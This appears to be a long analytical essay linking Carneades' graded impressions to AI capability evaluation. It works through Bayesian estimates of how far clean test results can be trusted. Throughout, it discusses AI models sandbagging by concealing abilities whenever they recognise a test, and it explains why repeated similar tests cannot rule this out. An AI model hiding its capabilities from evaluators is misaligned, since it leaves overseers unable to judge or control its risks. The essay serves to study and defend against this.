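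The time available also matters. Sextus describes a man fleeing his enemies who comes to a ditch and has the impression that enemy soldiers are lying in ambush there. He acts on this impression without checking it and swerves away at once. His life is at stake, so importance alone would call for the highest grade, but he would be foolish to stop and investigate.

Sextus does not say why so little checking is reasonable when so much is at stake. The reason is probably that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the man avoids an ambush that isn't there, he has gone a little out of his way, but if he ignores a real one, he may die. The same quick glance would have been a poor reason to climb into the ditch if it had seemed empty. So the amount of checking an impression needs depends partly on what one means to do because of it. An unconfirmed sign of a dangerous capability may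 be enough to justify delaying a release, while an equally unconfirmed clean result is a much weaker reason to go ahead. The man also has no control over how long he has, whereas a developer usually sets its own release date, so a shortage of time that it has created is a weaker excuse for checking so little.

In Sextus' other main example, there is time to check. A man enters an unlit room, mistakes a coil of rope for a snake and jumps over it. So far he has acted like the fugitive. Then he turns back and sees that the coil is not moving, which inclines him to think it is not a snake. But he knows that snakes lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick. He accepts that it is not a snake only after it fails to react.

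The man prods the coil because its stillness is weak evidence, since a cold snake would also lie still. Prodding is a better test if a cold snake would react to it, but it is not conclusive, because a snake that was numb enough might ignore the stick. Testers who follow a low score with stronger elicitation reason as the man does when he prods. Dillon suggests he should have fetched a lantern in the first place. Light would reveal the coil's surface and shape, so it could correct a mistake that no amount of prodding would.

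The fugitive and the man with the rope endanger only themselves if they check too little. When an assembly vets a candidate for judge, the whole city bears the risk of a mistake, and people other than the candidate do the checking in public. A developer's situation is closer to this one, because releasing an AI system puts people at risk who had no say in how thoroughly the developer tested it.

Carneades' rule supports more checking in weightier matters, but it does not fix how much more. The Stoics thought inquiry had a natural end, because a cataleptic impression settles a question for good. Allen argues that the Academics could recognise no such end. Someone who stops checking may always have stopped too soon, and has only "a sense of when enough is enough" to guide him.

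### The two orders in Sextus

Sextus gives a shorter account of the grades in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, where the two higher grades change places. Thoroughly tested impressions come second, and those that are both thoroughly tested and undiverted come first. He explains thorough testing with the rope, and "undiverted" with the story of Alcestis, whose husband cannot believe she has come back from the dead.

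Most scholars prefer the order in M 7, because it comes from a longer and more detailed account and because the order in the *Outlines* is hard to make sense of. As Allen argues, once the man in the dark room has compared his impression with related ones and found that they agree, his impression is already undiverted, so a further grade would add nothing. In M 7, the top grade adds a definite step, the examination of the conditions. The Alcestis story does not support the order in the *Outlines* either, because her husband's impression is diverted, and Sextus needs an example of the opposite.

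Allen rejects R. G. Bury's translation of the Greek word for "undiverted" as "irreversible". That translation could help defend the *Outlines*, since an irreversible impression would rank above one that had merely passed some tests. But in M 7 the same word describes the middle grade, and there would be no point in testing an impression further if nothing could overturn it. Cicero's Latin equivalent always means that nothing has impeded the impression, never that nothing could. The translation would also contradict Carneades' general view that error remains possible after any number of checks.

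M 7 has its own inconsistencies. Sextus later returns to the order of the *Outlines*, and he uses two Greek verbs for testing more or less interchangeably. The rope example goes straight from a merely persuasive impression to a tested one, with no obvious place for the middle grade. One of the two families of manuscripts lacks the words that separate the middle grade from the highest at an important point. Cicero never sets out three grades and says only that the wise man follows persuasive impressions if nothing impedes them.

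Allen concludes that Carneades may never have intended three ordered grades. He may have described two kinds of check, comparison with related impressions and examination of the conditions, which can be done in either order. Someone might check whether the light is too poor before comparing what he sees with anything else. On this reading, an impression is undiverted only with respect to the checks it has undergone so far, and the next one may overturn it. Allen admits that the three-grade reading can be defended, and his own reading requires Sextus or his source to have misunderstood Carneades.

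His version is still the better guide to practice. A new elicitation method can undermine a clean result months later, whereas a ladder suggests that an impression keeps its rank once it has earned it. It also makes sense to check a test's conditions early, because if the elicitation was weak, ten such tests agreeing means little.

### What "persuasive" means

The Greek word *pithanon* comes from the verb for persuading. Modern scholars disagree about whether a person who follows a persuasive impression must take it to be true or likely.

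Michael Frede, Richard Bett and Myles Burnyeat hold that a persuasive impression is simply one that convinces somebody. As Obdrzalek describes his position, Frede distinguishes making a claim from having a view. Someone who makes a claim takes something to be true and thinks there are reasons for it, while someone who merely has a view is left with an impression and goes along with it. On this account, people sometimes examine a matter before they act because it happens to make them look again, not because examining it makes their impression more likely to be true. Bett allows that following an impression can be a deliberate act, though he too thinks it involves no commitment to the impression's truth. Burnyeat regards the whole theory as a manoeuvre against the Stoics.

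This reading keeps Carneades consistent. If following an impression does not involve taking it to be true, he can follow impressions and still withhold assent. The reading also fits Cicero's report that the wise man answers yes or no according to how things appear to him, without assenting.

Obdrzalek objects that the reading makes the checks pointless. She asks why a person should test the quality of the air "and not, say, dance a jig instead". Testing the air makes sense only if it bears on whether the impression is true. She adds that a criterion has to help people decide. If "persuasive" only means "able to move somebody to act", the advice to act on persuasive impressions is empty, and animals follow it as well as philosophers do. On her own reading, which Harald Thorsrud shares, a person who follows a persuasive impression takes it to be probably true but allows that it may be false.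 She thinks that when Cicero's wise man withholds assent, he is declining to accept something as beyond doubt.

She also argues from Sextus's wording. He complains that when the Academics call something good, they are convinced that its being good is more *pithanon* than its not being good. If the word meant only "persuasive", he would be criticising them for finding persuasive what persuades them, which is hardly a fault. The complaint makes sense if they were claiming that their judgement was likely to be true.

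Reinhardt offers a third account in *Pithana and probabilia* (2018). He proposes that an impression is persuasive before any testing because its content is consistent with what the person already thinks. Clearness makes this possible but does not itself constitute persuasiveness. He denies that initial persuasiveness is a brute fact or that it has any link with probability, even in a loose, everyday sense.

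The nine conditions seem to me to favour Obdrzalek, since nearly all of them concern things that make perception more or less accurate.

 

Reinhardt's proposal may still be right about the lowest grade, where nobody has checked anything. He explains what makes an impression persuasive, whereas Obdrzalek mainly explains what a person accepts once it has persuaded him. Someone could find an impression persuasive because it fits his existing views, and therefore take it to be probably true. If Reinhardt is right, first impressions inherit the faults of the views they fit. For example, a developer that expects its system to be weak would find a low score convincing before anyone has looked at how the test was run.

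### Why the grades are not numerical probabilities

Cicero translated *pithanon* as *probabilis*, which Allen renders as "approvable". The usual English word is "probable", but Carneades did not mean a number between zero and one. Obdrzalek thinks Ian Hacking goes too far in claiming that Europe had no concept of probability before the seventeenth century. In her view, the Greeks had a rough sense that some things are likelier than others, but no theory of probability or method of calculating it. They played dice, and Athenian lenders charged more interest on riskier voyages. Aristotle remarked that repeating a throw of the dice is easy once or twice but impossible ten thousand times.

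Carneades' grades record which checks an impression has passed, not how likely it is to be true. He did not say how much support each check adds, or how to combine a check that succeeds with one that fails. A higher grade need not even mean a greater chance of truth. A man with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost sure, without checking anything, that he will lose, but he may be less sure that a distant figure is his friend, even after careful testing. Likewise, we cannot conclude that a clean test result is 90% reliable, or assign it any other percentage, just because it has passed three checks. To estimate its reliability, we have to ask how often each check would expose a mistake if there were one.

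### Checks that rest on further impressions

A sceptic can object that every check depends on another impression. Someone who checks that the light is good relies on their impression of the light. If they test that impression too, they need another, and they either go on forever or stop at an impression they have not tested.

The Stoics had a way out of this regress. Allen explains that they and the Academics agreed that people rub their eyes and move closer when they are unsure what they see, but understood this behaviour differently. The Stoics thought such efforts help produce an impression that guarantees its own truth, so no further reasons are needed. The Academics counted the good light and the short distance among the reasons for accepting the impression, and one can question those reasons in turn. Carneades had rejected self-guaranteeing impressions, so he could not use the Stoic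 solution.

Carneades could reply that a fallible check is still useful. The man with the stick relies on touch as well as sight, and the two seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Their agreement makes a mistake less likely, though neither is certain. No single impression has to be certain if the impressions support one another.

This reply is good as long as the checks can fail independently. A dreamer may dream that he has prodded the snake and fetched a lantern. Sextus' list requires that the perceiver not appear mad, but a madman is badly placed to judge this of himself. In both cases, the fault that corrupts the impression also corrupts the checks, so repeating them achieves little. Another person may be able to help, which is one advantage of Carneades' comparison with witnesses. Capability tests can have the same problem. If a system holds back whenever it recognises a test,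 ten tests that it recognises will give the same result without providing ten separate reasons to believe that it lacks the capability.

### Whether persuasive impressions are mostly true

Carneades trusted persuasive impressions because he held that they are mostly true. According to Sextus, he thought the rare false ones gave no reason to distrust the rest, since people in fact base their judgements and actions on what usually holds.

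Obdrzalek considers how a sceptic might support the claim that most persuasive impressions are true, and finds no satisfactory way. If Carneades was certain of the claim, he knew at least one thing for certain and was no longer a consistent sceptic. If he found it only persuasive, he was using one persuasive impression to support persuasive impressions in general, which is circular. He could not consistently reply that persuasive impressions are a good guide as long as most of them are in fact true, whether or not anyone can show it, because the Academics, in their argument from twins, had refused to let the Stoics rely on facts of that kind. Agreement among persuasive impressions is not enough either, because a consistent set of beliefs can be false.

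The objection is weaker in its historical setting. Obdrzalek notes that the Academics and their Stoic opponents both accepted that most impressions are true, so Carneades could rely on that premise. They disagreed about whether anyone could be certain of a particular impression. Carneades still had no answer for someone who doubts all impressions at once, but Obdrzalek thinks nobody since has found a satisfactory one either.

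We can choose between the grades without resolving that doubt, as long as impressions that pass the checks turn out false less often than those that do not. Experience can support this one check at a time. A man who often mistakes strangers for friends at dusk but seldom at noon has a reason to check the light. His evidence consists of other impressions, but anyone who weighs evidence has to rely on some impressions.

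Clean test results are harder to defend in this way, because developers have much less experience of finding out that a clean result was wrong than people have, over a lifetime, of correcting what they thought they saw. A capability that the tests missed may go unnoticed long after release. Developers can build a record by testing models whose abilities they already know, as in the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues. But the auditors did poorly in that exercise, so a developer cannot simply assume that clean results, like Carneades' persuasive impressions, are true for the most part.

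## Estimating the chance that a capability is present after clean tests

Developers can calculate roughly how much a clean test result should reassure them. They can put an upper limit on how often the system might succeed at a task it has failed in every test. They can also estimate the probability that the system has the capability at all, allowing for the possibility that it hid the capability during testing.

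### How often a system might still succeed

Suppose testers set a system the same task n times and it fails every time. Assume that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that one attempt does not affect another. The chance of a single failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p that would produce the run only 5% of the time, which means solving

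(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 10% after 30 failures, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

Even if all 300 attempts by the developer's staff fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 500 further attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the public could easily make that many attempts. To bring the upper bound on the success rate low enough that 500 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of any success, the testers would need to see about 29,000 failures with no successes, or roughly 58 failures for each later attempt.

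Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer network can make hundreds of quick attempts and knows at once if one has worked. In laboratory work, an attempt may take weeks, and a novice may be unable to tell the one good set of instructions from the 99 bad ones.

The rule also assumes that later attempts resemble the testers' own. If the testers wrote poor prompts, 3/n is an upper bound only on the success rate of poor prompts, and their failures are weak evidence of what a more skilled user could get from the system. A system that holds back during tests breaks the assumption completely, because it fails every test regardless of what it can do elsewhere.

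### The probability that the capability is present

Bayes' rule can take these possibilities into account. It starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence arrives, and produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

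Here the claim is that the capability is present, and the evidence is n clean tests. A "test" now means a whole round of testing, perhaps with hundreds of attempts, rather than a single attempt. If we assume that testers never mistake a lucky guess for the real ability, every test is clean when the capability is absent, so P(clean | absent) = 1, where the bar means "given that".

If the capability is present, all the tests can still come out clean in two ways:

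- With probability c, the system conceals the ability on every test. All n results are then certain to be clean.
- With probability 1 − c, it does not conceal the ability. Each test still has a chance m of missing it, through weak elicitation or badly chosen tasks. If the misses are independent, the chance that all n tests miss is mⁿ.

Adding the two gives

P(clean | present) = c + (1 − c)mⁿ

Since P(clean | absent) is 1, this is also the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives

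P(present | clean) = prior × [c + (1 − c)mⁿ] ÷ (prior × [c + (1 − c)mⁿ] + 1 − prior)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Based on earlier models, it estimates a 20% prior probability that the model can. It thinks there is a 5% chance that a capable model would conceal the ability on every test (c), and a 30% chance that any one test would miss an unconcealed ability (m).

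Of 1,000 hypothetical models in the same position, 800 lack the capability and 200 have it. Ten of the 200 conceal it. The first test misses all ten of these and 30% of the other 190, which is 57. So 867 models have a clean result and 67 of them are capable, which makes the posterior 67/867, or 7.7%. A second test misses the same ten and 30% of the 57, and so on.

| Clean tests | Capable models missed by accident | Capable models concealing | Posterior | Posterior if c were zero |
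|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 17.1 | 10 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 10 | 1.29% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 | 1.23% | 0.00015% |

The first clean test cuts the probability from 20% to 7.7%. After the fifth, further tests of this kind barely lower it. However many the developer runs, the ten concealing models will test clean along with the 800 incapable ones, so the probability never falls below 10/810, or 1.23%.

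The last column shows the developer's estimate if it forgets to account for concealment. After ten clean tests, it would put the chance of the capability at less than one in 600,000, when the correct figure under the example's assumptions is about one in 81. The two calculations give nearly the same result after one test, so the mistake is easy to overlook when most developers would be checking their method.

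### Repeating a test and changing it

Repeating tests removes ordinary misses because each new test is another chance to find the capability. A different team may think of a better prompt, or the model may happen to do better on the new test. But by the definition of c, a model that conceals its ability does so on every test, so a sixth test will miss it just as the first five did.

Clean results also change which explanation is more likely if the capability is present. In the illustrative example, concealing models make up 15% of the capable models that pass one test, 37% of those that pass two, and 96% of those that pass five. After five clean results, concealment is therefore the main remaining concern. More tests of the same kind would help little, because they mainly catch capable models that aren't concealing, and few of those pass five tests.

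To lower c, the developer needs a test that could expose the ability even if the model is concealing it. One candidate is training the model on correct demonstrations of the task, which worked in the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues. Another is a test so much like ordinary use that the model does not detect it. Suppose a new test would expose a capable model 80% of the time, whether or not the model was concealing its ability from the earlier tests. If this test also finds nothing after the five ordinary tests, the posterior falls from 1.29% to 0.26%, whereas a sixth clean ordinary test would have lowered it only to 1.25%.

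The improvement depends entirely on that 80%. If the new test looks different but the model recognises it just as easily, it only repeats the earlier tests. Training may also teach an incapable model to do the task. P(clean | absent) is then below 1, and a success no longer proves that the original model had the ability.

The formula also assumes that ordinary misses are independent, which is probably too optimistic. Some abilities are harder to bring out than others, so a miss on one test makes a miss on the next more likely. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for half of all capable models and 50% for the other half. The average is still 30%, but five clean tests now leave a posterior of 1.6% instead of 1.29%, because the capable models that keep passing are mostly those with the 50% miss rate.

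### Why failure-free testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Software engineers ran into similar limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. The event they fear is a failure, while in a capability test it is success at a dangerous task, but in both cases someone has to decide what to conclude from a long run of tests in which that event did not happen.

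*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the target most often quoted for civil airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This target is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

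In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Faster testing helps when inputs are rare. At ten test cases a second, testers would need only 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, but they would save no time on a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

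Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer starts with no view about how often a program fails and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer with a more confident prior could test for less time, but the extra confidence would come from the prior rather than the tests. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must already give the program about that chance before testing begins.

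Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to track records. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, an AI developer whose clean results had proved correct for ten earlier models could be about 92% confident in the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably optimistic, because it treats each new product as similar to the old ones. That is a large assumption for AI models, since developers usually build a new one to do what the old ones could not.

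One proposed way around the problem was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder, so that different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Different testing teams could overlook the same capability for a similar reason.

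Butler and Finelli add that a feasible experiment may not reveal this dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would expect a joint failure only once in ten billion hours, underestimating the rate a thousandfold.

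Testing can still be useful for more modest claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that this will be practical in every case. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit they had never proposed. What testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but the added tests shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method for recognising wrong outputs could be trusted.

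This doubt applies to capability tests as well. If a faulty scoring program marks every answer wrong, all the results will be clean, however often the test is repeated. In the formula, a fault shared by all the tests has the same effect as concealment by the model. So even a developer that is sure its model would never sandbag has a reason to set c above zero.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

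Bayes' rule needs a prior, and for a new system nobody knows what it should be. Two people with the same test results can reach different posteriors because they chose different priors. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, that reduces this dependence. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% confident that this program fails less than once in 100,000 uses". Many priors fit that statement, so the method applies Bayes' rule to all of them and reports the least favourable answer.

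Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can affect the amount of testing required. They calculate how many failure-free uses of a program would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will also be failure-free. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. They then divide the possible failure rates into three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and give each range the same total probability as before, without specifying how that probability is spread within the range. In the worst case, the program now needs 46,861 failure-free uses. The uniform prior's assumptions about the spread within each range, for which the assessor might have had no evidence, had therefore reduced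 the required testing by about nine-tenths.

The worst-case prior is chosen for caution, and nobody has to believe it. It depends on the claim being assessed, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. The method still needs some starting beliefs, and Salako and Muhammad say that even these partial beliefs strongly influence the answer for the most demanding reliability targets.

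*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers a closer parallel to concealment. It drops the assumption that tests are independent and allows some probability that one success makes another more likely. This could happen if the test cases are all unusually easy, or if the testers cannot notice certain failures. In one case, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system contains no faults. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough, but that confidence levels off below 100%. By then, the only remaining explanations are that the system has no faults or that the tests would have shown no failures even if it did, and a different kind of evidence is needed to tell which is true.

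Their limit, θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), has almost the same form as the floor in the capability formula. Here θ is the prior probability that the software has no faults, φ is the prior probability that successes come in runs, and b is the highest acceptable failure rate, which is tiny. In the illustrative example, the prior probability that the capability is absent is 80%, and the probability that it is present and concealed is 1% (20% × 5%). Using these as θ and φ gives a limit of 98.8%, which leaves 1.2%, the same as the floor.

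Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of good results can eventually lower confidence. This happens if the assessor thinks the software is probably good but not perfect. Such software should fail occasionally, so if it never does, the assessor starts to doubt the tests. Something similar could happen in capability testing. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of appearing capable by luck on each test, while a concealing model never does. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the posterior falls to about 2.1% after four clean tests, then starts to rise, and reaches 9.3% after twenty. Testers therefore have a reason to suspect sandbagging when a model fails even the easy items that a weak model would sometimes get right.

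### If the prior and c are guesses

One objection is that the developer in the example made up its numbers, and that a real developer could do little better. This is partly right, but more so for some of the three inputs than for others.

Developers can estimate m by testing models whose abilities they already know. The auditing results from 2025 and 2026 described earlier show how rough such estimates still are. Anthropic's automated auditor missed three of the ten models with planted behaviours, which happens to match the 30% in the example, but with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Finding odd behaviour is also a different task from bringing out an ability. The value of m matters less as clean tests accumulate. Across that interval, the posterior in the example ranges from 2.8% to 14% after one clean test, but only from 1.2% to 1.5%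 after ten.

The value of c is much harder to estimate, because it is the chance that a capable model tries to conceal its ability multiplied by the chance that the tests fail to expose a model that does. Exercises with planted sandbaggers help estimate only the second chance. They cannot show how often real models conceal abilities, because the researchers decide how many of the models will sandbag. Even for the second chance, the evidence is limited. In the final round of the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, before the auditors could train the models freely, they missed one of two sandbagging models, which is compatible with almost any miss rate.

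The prior has a better basis, since earlier models and related abilities give some guide to it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, deal with a similar difficulty by making only conservative claims about how failure-free running changes the probability that a program is perfect. An AI developer can apply a simple version of the same caution by repeating the calculation with a range of inputs. The table gives the lowest posterior that any number of repeated clean tests could reach.

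| Prior | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 1.23% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

The floor varies more than 300-fold across the table, so no single entry, including 1.23%, is reliable enough to quote as a measurement. With a prior of 20%, repeated clean tests could bring the probability below a developer's target of 1% if c were 4% but not if it were 5%, and no existing evidence can distinguish values of c that close together.

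Other conclusions hold throughout the table. A clean test always lowers the probability that the capability is present, as long as the test had some chance of finding it and incapable models always test clean. Whatever the prior, repeated tests can reduce the odds by at most a factor of 1/c, which is 100 if c is 1% and 5 if c is 20%. Repeating the test also soon becomes less informative. With a miss rate of 30%, concealment accounts for most of the remaining probability by the second, third or fourth clean test, depending on which of the three values of c is right. So even a developer that cannot say whether c is 1% or 20% should switch to a different kind of test after about four clean results.

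Only setting c to exactly zero changes the conclusions, because the floor then disappears and enough repetition will justify any degree of confidence. Experience in other industries is a reason to distrust figures obtained that way. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses showing accidents to be extremely improbable are often wrong. If ten clean tests seem to leave less than one chance in 600,000 that a model is dangerous, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far higher.

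## What to do when the evidence conflicts

The estimates so far were for cases where every test came out clean. A developer may instead have five clean results and one alarming one, or two teams of testers who disagree about the same model. Carneades treated disagreement among impressions as a reason to hold back. Modern philosophers ask what a contrary report counts against, and statisticians use Bayes' rule to weigh the reports against each other. Engineers who combine data from several sources have often used a formula called Dempster's rule, which discards the disagreement and rescales what is left.

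### The chain of impressions

Carneades thought of impressions as links in a chain and checked each against its neighbours, as a doctor checks hot skin against the pulse. When two reports disagree, a follower of Carneades investigates further before trusting either. This is good advice if a patient has hot skin and a normal pulse, since he may have been sitting by a fire. But the disagreement shows only that something in the chain is wrong, not which link, and a person who guesses wrongly will reject a true impression.

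Sextus' two examples end this way. In the version of the Troy legend that Euripides used, the real Helen spent the war in Egypt while a phantom of her went to Troy. Menelaus sailed away with the phantom, left it on his ship, and met his real wife on the island of Pharos. He saw her clearly but would not accept that she was Helen, because he believed Helen was on the ship. In the other story, Alcestis had died in place of her husband Admetus, and Hercules brought her back from the underworld. Admetus also saw his wife clearly but did not believe it was her, because he reasoned that she had died and that the dead do not rise.

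Menelaus has less of an excuse than Admetus. Admetus relied on the belief that the dead do not return, which all human experience supported, and it is hard to say what he should have done differently, except take longer to decide. Menelaus preferred his older impression to the new one without examining either, though he could have gone back to check on the woman he had left behind. In Euripides' play, the confusion ends when a servant reports that she has vanished into the air. A developer with five clean results and one alarming one is more like Menelaus. It will be tempted to dismiss the alarming result because it clashes with the other five, but those five are misleading if the model concealed its ability every time.

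Allen thinks the Academics designed these stories as counterexamples to the Stoics, who said the mind can no more resist a cataleptic impression than a scale can fail to register a weight. Both husbands know their wives well and see them in ideal conditions, so they have the kind of impression the Stoics meant, yet they reject it. Allen argues that they do so reasonably. If he is right, a person who uses his judgement as well as possible will sometimes reject an impression the Stoics thought irresistible.

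Later Stoics accepted the examples but added that a cataleptic impression is the criterion of truth only "when it has no obstacle". Without an obstacle, they said, it all but takes us by the hair and drags us to assent. They conceded a lot by adding this. As Allen says, if other impressions can sometimes count against a clear one, they might do so on any occasion, and clearness then creates only a presumption. He suggests the Stoics could have replied that each husband assents for a moment and then gives in to a plausible but faulty argument, much as they explained weakness of will as rapid wavering between two judgements. But that reply works only if the husbands reasoned badly, which is hard to believe of Admetus.

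A system's success at a dangerous task is the closest thing in capability testing to an impression that settles a question by itself. Testers accept it with a similar proviso, that there is no obstacle such as a leaked answer or a broken scoring program. Carneades' objection applies here too, because nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance.

### Suspending judgement when the sides are equal

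Sextus belonged to the Pyrrhonists, a sceptical school that set appearances and arguments against one another until both sides seemed equally convincing. A person who then has no reason to prefer either side suspends judgement, and Sextus reports that peace of mind follows.

Sextus also had advice for someone who meets an argument he cannot answer. Before the founder of a school was born, he says, nobody knew the school's argument, although it was already there to find. In the same way, an equally good opposing argument may exist that nobody has found yet. This reasoning applies to clean test results, because new elicitation methods can overturn them. But it applies equally to every other result, so it cannot help a developer tell a well-tested model from a barely tested one.

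The Pyrrhonists could act without settling the question. They followed appearances, including their bodily needs, the laws and customs of their city, and the skills they had learned. Critics objected that this gave them no way to choose between conflicting appearances. A Pyrrhonist developer could fall back on law or company policy, but whoever wrote the policy for unresolved cases must have had a view about how to handle them.

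Suspending judgment is appropriate only when the evidence on both sides is equally strong, and someone has to assess whether it is. If five clean results share a flaw, they may only roughly balance one alarming result, or be weaker than it, even though they may look like a strong case that the capability is absent.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Most reasons support a conclusion unless further information cancels that support. The philosopher John Pollock called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true.

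In Pollock's standard example, a person believes that an object is red because it looks red. If someone reliable tells him that it is blue, he has a rebutting defeater. If he learns that a red lamp is shining on it, he has an undercutting defeater. He can no longer judge the object's colour by how it looks, but he has no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

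A developer might conclude that its model cannot break into computer networks because the model failed five tests. New evidence can rebut or undercut that conclusion. An outside researcher would rebut it by getting the model to break into a network. Discovering that the model recognised all five tests, and so could have failed them deliberately, would undercut it. If that discovery removes all the support the tests gave, the developer has no more evidence either way than it had before the first test.

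A defeater can itself be defeated. Menelaus' memory of leaving Helen on the ship rebutted his impression that she was in front of him. News that the gods had made a phantom Helen would have undercut the memory, and his impression would again have given him reason to believe she was there. So Pollock's method can sometimes show which of two conflicting reports to set aside, which the comparison with a chain cannot do.

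Engineers use the idea in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers write their doubts into the argument as defeaters and try to answer each one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a version called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as reviewers eliminate reasons to doubt it. They added a third kind of defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence itself. In the network tests, for example, the scoring program might have marked correct answers as wrong.

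This practice makes people look for trouble, which is valuable when a developer wants to release its system. But a safety case in which reviewers have answered nineteen out of twenty doubts may still be worthless if the remaining doubt is that the model recognises every test. The structure also leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of.

Pollock's treatment of the strength of arguments causes further difficulty. He held that when two equally strong arguments rebut each other, neither conclusion is justified, which brings him close to the Pyrrhonists. He also held that separate arguments for the same conclusion do not add up, so a person should go by the strongest of them. He had a point, because two witnesses who have talked to each other may provide weaker evidence than one. But if two witnesses are independent, their agreement is stronger evidence than the word of either, and calculating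 how much stronger takes something like Bayes' rule.

### How far a warning sign should move the estimate

In the previous section's illustrative example, the developer puts the probability that its model can break into a well-defended network at 1.29% after five clean tests. Researchers then apply a probe, a tool that examines the model's internal activity for signs of a hidden capability, and it flags the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe flags 60% of capable models that tested clean and 20% of incapable ones.

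Out of 100,000 hypothetical models, 80,000 incapable models and 1,046 capable ones would pass all five tests. The probe would flag 16,000 of those incapable models and 628 of the capable ones, so only 628 of the 16,628 flagged models, or 3.8%, would be capable. A flag roughly triples the probability that a model is capable, because the probe is three times as likely to flag a capable model as an incapable one.

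What a second probe adds depends on its relation to the first. Suppose it has the same 60% and 20% rates.

| Result of the second probe | Relation to the first probe | Probability that the capability is present |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Independent | 10.5% |
| Flag | Copies the first result half the time, otherwise independent | 5.0% |
| Flag | Always repeats the first result, errors included | 3.8% |
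| No flag | Independent | 1.9% |

A second flag triples the odds again if the probes are independent, but adds nothing if the second probe always agrees with the first. Even partial dependence removes most of the gain. Two probes are likely to share errors if researchers built both from the same small set of models with planted abilities, or if both react to something harmless, such as a model's familiarity with computer security.

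The last row uses Bayes' rule to combine two conflicting reports. The flag triples the odds that the model has the capability, and the clear result halves them, because each probe clears 40% of capable models and 80% of incapable ones. The developer's final estimate is 1.9%, slightly higher than before either probe. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order, so the developer cannot make Menelaus' mistake of favouring a report because it came first.

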